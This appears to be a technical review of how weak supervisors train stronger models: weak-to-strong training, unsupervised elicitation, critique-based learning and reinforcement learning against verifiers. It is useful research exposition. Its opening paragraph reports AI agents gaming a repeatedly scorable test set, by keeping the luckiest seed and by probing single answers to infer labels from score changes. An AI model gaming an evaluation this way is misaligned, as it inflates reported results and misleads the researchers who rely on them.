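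A simpler method reached 0.68. It trained the student first on the half of the labels the supervisor was most confident in, and then on all of them at a lower learning rate.

The score of 0.97 calls for caution, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The researchers acknowledge that this made the test set more like a tuning set. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Others changed their answer to one test question at a time and inferred the correct label from the change in score. On mathematics, agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often right. On code, they ran the programs, which is a sensible way to judge code but makes no use of the supervisor.

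Transfer to new data is better evidence. Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied two ideas from the chat experiments to mathematics and code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code.

The researchers also tried the witness method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and preference data. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. The untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, possibly because the researchers had it choose with a single token, without reasoning first. A method that relies on what the student already knows can work only if the developer can draw out that knowledge.

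### Unsupervised elicitation

If the student's performance comes mostly from its own knowledge, the supervisor may be unnecessary. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) have a pretrained model label the data instead. Their method looks for a set of labels that help the model predict one another. For instance, a model given "honesty is more harmless than lying" marked as true should more easily predict that "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" is also true.

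The method gives a set of labels the score

U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The first part is high when the model can predict each label yᵢ from the other labels. The second penalises labels that can't both be right, such as two different answers to one sum. Without this penalty, the method could get a good score by marking everything as true.

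There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all. The search starts by labeling about eight examples at random. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the new labels if the score rises and sometimes even if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on. Because the search can return to earlier examples, poor initial labels do only moderate damage. Finally, the model trains on the resulting labels.

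| Task | Labels found by the search | GPT-4o's labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 (correct) |
| Judging answers on TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 (correct) |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 (correct) |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 (crowd workers) |

Wen, Ankner and colleagues made sets of labels that were as accurate as the search's labels but had random errors, and models learned less from them.

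*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. The most consistent set of labels is also the one with the shortest description according to the pretrained model, and preferring short descriptions protects against fitting noise. But labels with a short description can still be wrong. In Krestnikov's experiments, small models learned a consistent false rule about as easily as the truth. A model could likewise label every function by the rule "Code is fine if it looks like most published code" without contradicting itself.

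The result on TruthfulQA suggests that this need not happen. Its questions target common misconceptions, yet the search found labels that were nearly as useful as the correct ones for a model with 70 billion parameters, though the correct labels were moderately better for one with eight billion. The model had apparently learned the difference between what is true and what people often say. However, labels based on TruthfulQA's surface clues would also be easy to predict from one another.

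The search can't find a standard that the model has no reason to use. Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems, counting the one that mentioned the sun as better. Given only the instruction to choose the better poem, the model did no better than chance. The search would also fail to find an editor's unusual taste.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for more realistic failures. Instead of the full search, they used a less compute-intensive procedure that labels examples in a prompt and repeats this with the new labels. They report that Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found it about as accurate as the full search. They also tested methods that look for a direction in the model's hidden states separating true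 from false.

The first problem arose when another feature was more prominent than truth. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points when the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the question was whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

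The second was unbalanced data. The task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe. No unsupervised method exceeded an AUC of 0.75. A classifier trained on correct labels for a much easier task, comparing numbers, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an eight-billion-parameter one.

Finally, the methods were overconfident on questions without a factual answer. Their scores for political opinions were about as extreme as their scores for mathematics solutions. Combining several methods helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, so their results may not fully apply to either.

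### Criticism instead of labels

A supervisor who can't tell whether an answer is right may still notice that it skips a step. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model criticises a strong model's answer, and the strong model then revises it. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, a 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1% with criticism from a 3.8-billion-parameter model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

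Some of the gain may come from the second attempt alone, since Jin and colleagues did not test revision without criticism. They did reuse criticisms that had led the strong model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. With 16 attempts at each IFEval task, the model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of tasks without criticism, 90.8% with ordinary criticism and 88.0% with harmful criticism. On GPQA Diamond, harmful criticism removed the whole gain, so the content of the criticism clearly mattered there.

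They also train the strong model to answer as if it had received good criticism. To do this, they keep only criticisms that lead to a correct revised answer, so someone or something must already be able to recognise a correct answer.

### Human supervisors and unknown answers

Nearly all of these supervisors were small models, and the few comparisons with people give mixed support. Iterative label refinement worked with people as supervisors. In the chatbot comparison by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, one crowd worker labelled each training example, and a majority of four set the standard for the test. A model can do better than one worker by that standard if it avoids individual slips, but it gets no credit for correcting an error that most workers share.

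When the task was to guess a blogger's gender, answers could be checked independently against the gender the blogger had stated. Five people averaged 60% on the test, and the model trained on its own consistent labels reached about 80%. People labelled only 53.8% of the 48 training examples correctly, and a model with these examples in its prompt fell well short of 80%. The set was very small, but here weak human supervision failed to bring out an ability that the model had.

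Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained two assistants based on Claude Sonnet 4, one using a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels and the other using a reward model trained on the search's labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the one without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they may not reflect users' preferences.

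The student may also have seen the answers during pretraining. Burns and colleagues point out that pretraining text probably contains questions much like those in their language tasks, which would make the student's knowledge unusually easy to bring out. For the largest models, five examples in a prompt often did about as well as fine-tuning. Their image experiment avoids this problem because the student had learned from unlabeled pictures, and the student still recovered 41.5% of the gap. Questions from doctors or programmers that nobody has answered well in writing would be a harder test.

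Researchers can calculate a PGR only where they know the correct answers. Nobody knows them in the cases where weak supervision would be most useful, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could fail in those cases without anyone noticing.

People also make different mistakes from those small models make. A large student's pretraining data contains few examples of a small model's errors, which it seems to have trouble copying, but many examples of human errors. If most of the programmers who label its training examples think the overflow check is unnecessary, the student will recognise their view and could easily learn to predict what programmers say instead of what is safe. Burns and colleagues expect this kind of imitation to be a bigger problem with human supervisors than it was in their experiments.

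## When a student corrects its supervisor's errors and when it inherits them

Weak-to-strong training penalises a student for every disagreement with its supervisor, even when the supervisor is wrong. A student that outperforms its supervisor has therefore partly failed to imitate it, as it was trained to do. Theorists have proposed several explanations for this failure, but most of the mechanisms they describe do little to prevent a student from inheriting an error that all the supervisors share.

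### Misfit and gain

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) studies models that predict numbers. A model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the correct values. The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels.

Suppose a supervisor labels four patients with the number of days each should take a drug. The student can only tell whether a patient is an adult or a child, so it has to give the same number to everyone in each group. It learns the average label in each group because that minimizes the squared difference from the supervisor's labels.

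| Patient | Correct number of days | Supervisor's label | Student's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adult | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Second adult | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| First child | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Second child | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The supervisor's error is (9 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 3.5, the student's error is 1, and the misfit is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5. The student's gain, 3.5 − 1, equals the misfit. The student could not reproduce the differences between labels within a group, so it dropped that part of the error. The labels were also one day too long on average in both groups, and the student inherited that error in full.

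The general result has a geometric form. Picture every possible set of predictions as a point, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their predictions. The sets of predictions that the student can produce form a flat surface. The truth lies on this surface, and the supervisor's labels lie somewhere above it. Training moves the student to the point on the surface closest to the labels, which is directly below them. The truth, the student and the labels are then the corners of a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

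supervisor's error = student's error + misfit

The student may be able to reach only part of the surface. If that part is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the angle at the student is at least a right angle and the gain is at least as large as the misfit.

The proof assumes that the student can represent the truth and finds the exact closest point. Charikar and colleagues show that small departures from these assumptions add only small error terms. Convexity is a stronger restriction. It holds when developers train only a model's last linear layer, but not in general when they fine-tune the whole network. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result to classification with cross-entropy. They also dropped the convexity assumption for students that combine k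 models, though this adds an error term that shrinks as k grows.

In simulations by Charikar and colleagues, the gain and the misfit were nearly equal. They also trained students to predict physical properties of molecules, such as solubility, and used the supervisor's error minus the misfit to choose among eight supervisors. For one property, the supervisor with the lowest value, 0.90, produced the best student, although that student's actual error was 1.07. A developer needs some correct labels to do this calculation, because it uses the supervisor's true error.

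A large misfit alone does not show improvement. When the researchers cut the simulated pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250, the larger network learned worse features than the smaller one. Its disagreements with the smaller network then corresponded to lost accuracy.

### Neighbouring examples

In classification, a student can also correct its supervisor's errors by treating similar inputs alike. Suppose ten functions differ only in their variable names, all ten need an overflow check, and the supervisor labels seven of them correctly. A student that has to give all ten the same answer matches more of the labels by giving the correct one, so it learns the correct answer for all ten.

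*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) turned this idea into a bound on the student's error. The bound is useful when mislabelled and correctly labelled examples are often neighbours and the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. It assumes that the supervisor mislabels fewer than half of the examples with any given true answer.

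They tested the theory on film reviews, using a crude rule as the supervisor. The rule labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and gave no label if the counts were equal. A student given only word counts could have copied this rule exactly, but the actual student was a linear classifier that used features from a pretrained language model. The table gives error rates, using the student's worst result from five training runs.

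| True sentiment | Rule, where it gave a label | Student, on the same reviews | Student, where the rule gave no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the rule's errors on negative reviews but made no net corrections on positive ones. The theory had predicted this difference. Lang and colleagues used paraphrases to measure how well the correctly labelled reviews were connected to the wrongly labelled ones, and found a weaker connection among the positive reviews.

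If a supervisor mislabels seven of the ten functions instead of three, the same mechanism makes the student worse. The student learns the wrong answer for all ten, including the three the supervisor labelled correctly, just as a majority vote would.

### Regularisation, early stopping and limited data

Regularisation discourages a model from fitting irregular details, for example by penalising large parameter values. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove that in simple linear models, a well-regularised student can correct the errors of an under-regularised supervisor. They also show that in a nonlinear model, a student can learn a task's easy features from its supervisor and use its own pretraining for harder features that the supervisor cannot capture.

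Experiments with large language models give less support to regularisation. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay and dropout, two common forms of regularisation, and found no significant improvement. Their students already had trouble copying the supervisor's mistakes, and the researchers suggest that regularisation could matter more where copying is easy.

Early stopping helps if the student learns the right pattern faster than it learns the supervisor's errors. Suppose each training step closes 20% of the remaining distance to the right pattern and 1% of the remaining distance to the errors. After 10 steps, the student has learned 89% of the pattern and 10% of the errors. After 500 steps, it has learned nearly all of both. The student might learn a simple, consistent error as quickly as the right pattern, in which case early stopping would not help.

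In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) ask whether a student needs any such advantage. In their first setting, the teacher and student are linear models of the same size, both trained in the same way until they fit their labels exactly, with no regularisation or early stopping. They prove that the student can still outperform its teacher if the number of teacher-labelled examples, m, is in the right range.

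When the number of examples, m, is smaller than the number of parameters, many parameter settings fit the labels, and this kind of training finds the one with the smallest overall size. That confines the student to an m-dimensional part of the parameter space, which may contain most of the useful signal but not all of the teacher's noise. The student loses the signal if m is too small and inherits the noise if m is too large. Depending on the data and the noise level, the values of m that work can form a single interval, two separate intervals, or the whole range below the number of parameters.

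Language models show a similar upper limit. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports experiments in which students learned from up to 512 billion tokens of teacher output. Students larger than their teachers outperformed them only when this data was limited. With enough data, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's.

The noise in Zeinalpour and Najafi's model is independent of the input, like a slip of the pen. Their result gives no reason to expect that limited data would also remove a mistake the teacher makes consistently.

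### Equally accurate supervisors with different students

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, extended the geometric account to several supervisors and to students that cannot represent the truth exactly. They split a supervisor's error e into a part that the student can represent, e_in, and a part that it cannot, e_out. Let A be the error that the student would have after training on correct labels. Then

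supervisor's error = |e_in|² + |e_out|²

student's error = A + |e_in|²

The student improves on its supervisor only if |e_out|² is greater than A. If the student can represent the truth, A is zero and the gain equals the misfit, as before.

In the main example, A is 2 and the two supervisors have errors of 8 and 2. For each supervisor, the student can represent either all of the error or none of it. The table compares two cases, with a separate student for each supervisor.

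| | Student cannot represent the larger error | Student can represent the larger error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' errors | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 |
| Error each student inherits | 0 and 2 | 8 and 0 |
| Students' total errors | 2 and 4 | 10 and 2 |
| Supervisors' average error | 5 | 5 |
| Students' average error | 3 | 6 |

The supervisors are equally accurate in both cases, yet training on their labels helps on average in one and does harm in the other.

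A less accurate supervisor can therefore be the better teacher. Suppose two adults each need 10 days of treatment. An erratic trainee prescribes 6 and 14 days, a mean squared error of 16. A specialist who always prescribes too long a course gives both 12 days, a mean squared error of 4. A student that gives all adults the same number learns the correct 10 days from the trainee and 12 from the specialist.

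Li and Cai prove that the usual way of weighting supervisors, which minimises the error of their combined labels, can be arbitrarily worse for the student than the best weighting, relative to the error that remains above A. In a simulation, the correlation between the supervisors' ranking by accuracy and their ranking by value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in random directions and 0.34 when errors had more structure. They leave measuring the difference for real supervisors to future work.

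### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal a common error

A developer who compares supervisors with one another can find where they differ but not what they all get wrong. Suppose three doctors recommend 9, 10 and 11 days for the same patient. If the correct number is 10, their errors are −1, 0 and +1. If it is 7, their errors are +2, +3 and +4. The differences between the recommendations are the same in both cases.

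Li and Cai give the general argument. Write supervisor j's labels as g_j = f + e_j, where f is the truth. Now add any amount h to the truth and subtract it from every supervisor's error:

(f + h) + (e_j − h) = f + e_j = g_j

The labels are the same in both situations, so every student trained on them and every statistic calculated from them is also the same. The developer therefore cannot distinguish the two situations, however much unlabelled data they use or however many trial students they train.

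This uncertainty can change whether training on a supervisor is the right decision. In another of their examples, two supervisors' labels are consistent with either of two truths. Under one, the first supervisor has an error of 3.25 and its student has an error of 4.25, so training increases the error. Under the other, the same supervisor has an error of 11.25 and its student has an error of 8.25, so training reduces it. The best mixture gives this supervisor a weight of 5/8 under one truth and 3/8 under the other. Without correct labels, any method of deciding whether training on this supervisor helps will be wrong at least half the time under one of the two truths.

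Some methods estimate supervisors' reliability from how often they agree, but these methods must assume that the supervisors' errors are independent, which is false when the supervisors share an error. This limits only what a student can learn from the labels. A pretrained student might still recognise the error without new labels if its earlier training text included a correction of it.

### What a few correct labels add

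The information missing from unlabelled data is quite small. Let g be the supervisor's labels and s the student's predictions. The student's gain is the average of

(g − f)² − (s − f)² = g² − s² − 2f(g − s)

The f² terms cancel. The developer already knows g and s for every example, so the only unknown is the average of f(g − s). A random sample of correctly labeled examples, which Li and Cai call *anchors*, is enough to estimate it, so the developer doesn't need correct labels for every example.

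Choosing weights for m supervisors requires at most m − 1 such numbers, however many features the student has. With n anchors, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

v²(m − 1)/n

where v² is an upper limit on the average squared size of the correct labels. With five supervisors, 200 anchors and v² = 1, this comes to 0.02.

Li and Cai also simulated deciding, for each supervisor, whether its student would outperform it. They allowed a 10% chance of any wrong decision. With 256 supervisors, this took 749 anchors if the supervisors gave independent information and 100 to 110 if they duplicated one another.

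If every supervisor recommends two days too many, every weighted average of their labels will also be two days too high. The developer could use the anchors to detect the excess, but would then have to use them to correct the student, and Li and Cai's analysis does not cover that step. The analysis is also limited to squared error and to students that are linear in their labels, and all the experiments used synthetic data.

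Random anchors can also miss rare cases. If an error affects one example in 1,000, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no affected examples. The overflow bug is rare because the program fails only for very large values of n.

Choosing examples that are easy to check does not solve this problem. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, rated below cutoffs that ranged from 800 to 1300. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, these models did about as well as models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. But on language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often performed well.

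The anchors also have to be correct, since labels from a specialist who makes the same error as the supervisors contain the same h.

### Errors in human practice

An error that most practitioners share often follows a simple rule, such as "multiply n by the record size and request that much memory" or "prescribe an antibiotic for bronchitis". A strong student can easily represent such a rule, so the geometric account implies that it will inherit the error. Neighbouring examples do not correct the error, because they have the same wrong label. The pretraining data probably also contains many examples of the practice, so the student may tend to give the common answer even before it is trained on its supervisor's labels.

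This is an inference from theories about simplified models, but some experiments support parts of it. Burns and colleagues made artificial supervisors whose errors were either easy or hard for a student to copy. They made the easily copied errors with supervisors that used a subset of the student's own features, and the others by adding random noise to correct labels. The students generalised better when the errors were harder to copy. Krestnikov's results with random errors and a false rule applied consistently are consistent with this. Neither set of experiments used labels from human practitioners.

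The evidence is more mixed on whether a strong student has already learned the common error. The largest GPT-3 repeated popular misconceptions more often than smaller versions did, but the most capable recent models do well on the same questions. Training text includes many corrections of well-known misconceptions, which makes them easier for a student to avoid than a fault that specialists discuss in only a few technical documents.

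A student can also represent the right answer internally without outputting it. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on weak labels, then used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the models' internal activations. This classifier was right 78% of the time on average, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the original models and 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. It also did noticeably better than models fine-tuned on the weak labels alone. Training on partly wrong labels made the correct answers easier to extract, though the errors again came from small models, not people.

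### Very strong students and very weak supervisors

If a student outperforms its supervisor because it can't fit the supervisor's errors, a strong enough student should fit them. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection with the example of a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't predict the typos, so they learn as if someone had corrected most of them. A more capable reader could learn to predict the typos as well.

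One reply is that exact imitation takes much more ability than it seems to. The LessWrong post compares it to running old video games on a modern computer, which has to be far more powerful than the original console to reproduce it faithfully. In the post's coin example, a weak model splits its probability between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, so labels drawn from it one at a time are a random mixture of heads and tails. A student that can represent both coins but not a fair coin cannot reproduce this mixture, even though it has all the weak model's knowledge.

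Experiments have not shown a single point at which students stop correcting their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer mistakes on language tasks but recovered less of the performance gap in chess. *Distillation Scaling Laws* suggests that the amount of weakly labelled data matters as well as the difference in size between student and supervisor.

The limit could come sooner with human supervisors. The LessWrong post argues that a student could easily mimic a weak model if the student's pretraining text contained a lot of that model's output, and pretraining text contains a vast amount of human output.

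The post proposes limiting the total influence of the weak labels. Suppose a student starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a function needs an overflow check, and the supervisor keeps labelling such functions as safe without one. If every label halves the odds, ten labels reduce them to 9 to 1,024. Suppose instead that each label counts for less than the one before, so that all of them together can at most halve the odds. The odds then never fall below 4.5 to 1, and the student keeps its correct belief however many wrong labels it sees.

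The author had not worked out the formal details and did not expect the method to make superhuman performance more likely. According to the post, a student's performance is limited to roughly the best in its pretraining data, unless the way the network generalises takes it further. The limit on influence also preserves a student's mistaken beliefs. A student that starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the check is necessary could reach only 2 to 9, even if every label it received was correct.

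## Training against a verifier

A developer can also test a model's answers with a *verifier*, which is a program, measurement or judge that scores an answer without comparing it to a label or demonstration. A C function that writes past the end of its memory block when n is 268,435,457 fails the test, no matter how many programmers would have written it the same way.

Training against a verifier is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The training repeats four steps:

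1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. The verifier scores the answers.
3. Training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.
4. The updated model starts again on more questions.

People supply the questions and the verifier, but they don't have to show the model a good answer. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes a program that learns both from recordings of a flawed expert and from rewards for its own attempts. It relies less on the recordings once its own experience seems to be more useful, which lets it outperform the expert.

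### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied a version of this loop to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Its method, *expert iteration*, trains a neural network, the *apprentice*, to imitate the moves of a search program, the *expert*. The expert chooses each move by simulating thousands of continuations and recording who wins. In the next round, the apprentice suggests promising moves to the expert, which makes the search stronger and gives the apprentice better moves to imitate.

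In this work on the board game Hex, the verifier was the rules of the game, which determine who has won. In an early test, a network choosing moves without search won 87 of 162 games against the search program it had imitated. When the search program used the network's suggestions, it won 97% of its games against the original version. With twice as many simulations instead, it won only 56%. The final program learned without human games and beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion among Hex programs.

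Developers of language models often replace the search with repeated sampling. They generate many answers to each question, keep the ones the verifier accepts, and fine-tune the model on those. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from DeepSeek, reports that this works better when the answers come from the current model than when they all come from the initial one. The advantage appeared later in training, once the two models' answers differed more.

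### GRPO

The same paper introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which learns from rejected answers as well as accepted ones. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and an answer with reward rᵢ gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with positive scores more probable and answers with negative scores less probable, by an amount that depends on the score. Suppose a model writes eight C functions and two pass the test. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing function scores +1.73 and each failing one scores −0.58. If only one function passes, it scores +2.65, so rare successes have a large influence on training.

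GRPO is a variant of an older algorithm, PPO, which needs an extra network to estimate how well the model is likely to do. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this saves memory but usually means sampling far more answers per question. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers for each question.

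### What the training aims for

GRPO, in its original form, also penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself. The goal is to maximise the average reward minus β times the divergence between the new model and the old one. The ideal result is

new(y|x) = old(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This follows because the quantity to be maximised equals β log Z, which training cannot change, minus β times the model's divergence from this distribution. The divergence is zero only when the two match.

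Suppose a model gives the correct answer 5% of the time, one common mistake 60% of the time and other mistakes 35% of the time. With β = 0.2, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by e⁵, or about 148.

| Answer | Before training | Verifier accepts only the correct answer | Verifier also accepts the common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 89% | 8% |
| Common mistake | 60% | 7% | 92% |
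| Other mistakes | 35% | 4% | 0.4% |

When a common mistake outnumbers the correct answer twelve to one, training overturns that majority if the verifier rejects the mistake. Voting cannot do this, and imitation would reproduce the original percentages. If the verifier accepts both answers, the ratio stays at twelve to one. A smaller β doesn't help, because it makes both more likely at the expense of the other answers.

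The formula also multiplies each answer's old probability, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. Training against a verifier therefore works only if the model sometimes produces a correct answer and the verifier rejects the common mistake.

### Coverage

The first requirement is called *coverage*. Language models give almost every text at least a tiny probability, so in practice coverage depends on whether a correct answer turns up in the samples. If each sample has probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 16 samples, this is 56% for p = 5% but only 1.6% for p = 0.1%. With 512 samples, the chance for p = 0.1% rises to 40%.

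If every answer in a group fails, every reward equals the group's average, so all the GRPO scores are zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in standard training the model therefore learns least from the hardest questions, which could teach it the most. The scores are also zero when every answer passes, but the model has less to learn from those questions.

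Partial credit can sometimes get training started. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted puzzles from a game about sorting robots and invented a programming language for the solutions, so that no model could have seen them before. A Qwen3 model with four billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family in 128 attempts, and training it with ordinary GRPO made no progress. The researchers first rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, and almost no program passed every test. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

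Outside examples can also supply coverage. Cai and colleagues gave each model 256 attempts at every problem to find the problems at the edge of its ability. In each of three rounds, a teacher model wrote solutions to about 20 of these problems, and the model was trained first to imitate them and then with GRPO. Across five models, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The theorem by Amin and colleagues relies on similar help, and in experiments they found that outside answers helped most on the prompts that were hardest for the model.

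For a widespread mistake, coverage is often the easier requirement to meet. If three programmers in ten write the overflow check, a model trained on their code will usually include it in at least one of eight answers. If no programmer writes it, the model must work it out from other knowledge or get help.

### When checking is easier than producing

This kind of training is useful where checking an answer is easier than producing one. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check and much longer to solve. Amin and colleagues assume the same of arithmetic and programming, where a short program can often check whether an answer is correct.

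A verifier can catch a mistake that the person who built it doesn't know about. In the C example, the multiplication overflows for every n from 268,435,456 upwards, or about 94% of all 32-bit values. A tester who draws n at random and watches for writes outside the memory block will soon find the bug, even without having heard of integer overflow. But testing only 1, 10 and 100, as many people would, will never reveal it.

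*Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) gives a physical example. Skilled operators controlling a robot remotely almost always spilled small tomatoes from the plate it was carrying, but they could immediately say what had gone wrong. The researchers had a coding agent write software limits on the robot's movements and revise them after studying failed attempts. The operators' success rates on this and two other tasks rose from 0–10% to 70–90%. Like training against a verifier, the method used knowledge of failure where demonstrations were unavailable, though it corrected commands instead of rewarding good attempts.

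Checking an answer is sometimes no easier than producing one. Most people with bronchitis recover whether or not they take an antibiotic, so one patient's recovery is weak evidence that the prescription was right.

### AlphaGo Zero

Go meets both requirements unusually well. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. As in expert iteration, a search improved on the network's moves, and the network learned to predict the search's results.

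For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. It predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the successor, AlphaZero, as a form of expert iteration that reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says programs have exceeded human reasoning in board games, though it calls this a narrow domain.

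In Go, a player choosing moves at random can make any legal move, and every finished game has a winner, so training produces useful rewards from the start. A language model that typed random characters would almost never write a working C function, so it would almost never earn a reward. Developers therefore begin with imitation, which gives the model some coverage, and add the verifier afterwards.

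### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. An experimental version, R1-Zero, applied GRPO directly to a base model without first training it to imitate worked solutions. The rewards came mostly from automatic checks, such as comparing a final answer with the known result or running tests on code. Researchers call this method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

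R1-Zero learned to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says these habits arose from the training and that nobody programmed them. But similar habits also appear in base models, which have had no such training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,048 answers from base models on some of the hardest problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and found correct solutions that were long and reflective.

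### Whether the training adds abilities

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. They measured this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. DeepSeekMath had reported a similar pattern a year earlier, when training improved the majority answer but not pass@k.

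The two results can occur together because training optimizes the average reward. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to 0.1%. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. With 128 attempts, where one correct answer is enough, it falls from 96% to 56%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain the decline in much the same way in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* and also observed some skills getting worse during training.

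Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. Of 25 school word problems that the base model rarely solved, 24 had at least one valid solution from the model. Tests of code, where guessing is much harder, gave similar results. They also found that imitating a stronger model could extend the range of problems a model could solve.

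One objection, relayed in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), is that many experiments stop training too early, after a few hundred steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 answers per question. Its mathematics scores declined when they kept using 16 answers but rose again when they used 512. According to their simplified analysis, an update can lower the probability of correct answers that are missing from the sample. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. Better scores alone don't prove that the model gained an ability, but they show that a plateau can result from sampling too few answers.

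Another reply is that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model invented functions that transform text. Reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another then taught the model to handle new combinations, including longer ones, but imitation training on the same data did not. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues add that practising the functions one at a time was not enough, and that pass@k comparisons support the pessimistic view only on tasks where the base model already does well.

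Wang and colleagues disagree, arguing that training on single steps can help a model solve longer problems. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem in 0.24% of attempts. Raising accuracy on each step to 70% raises that figure to 17%. They trained models only on single operations in four invented algebraic systems, and the models then solved problems of up to five operations that they could not solve before.

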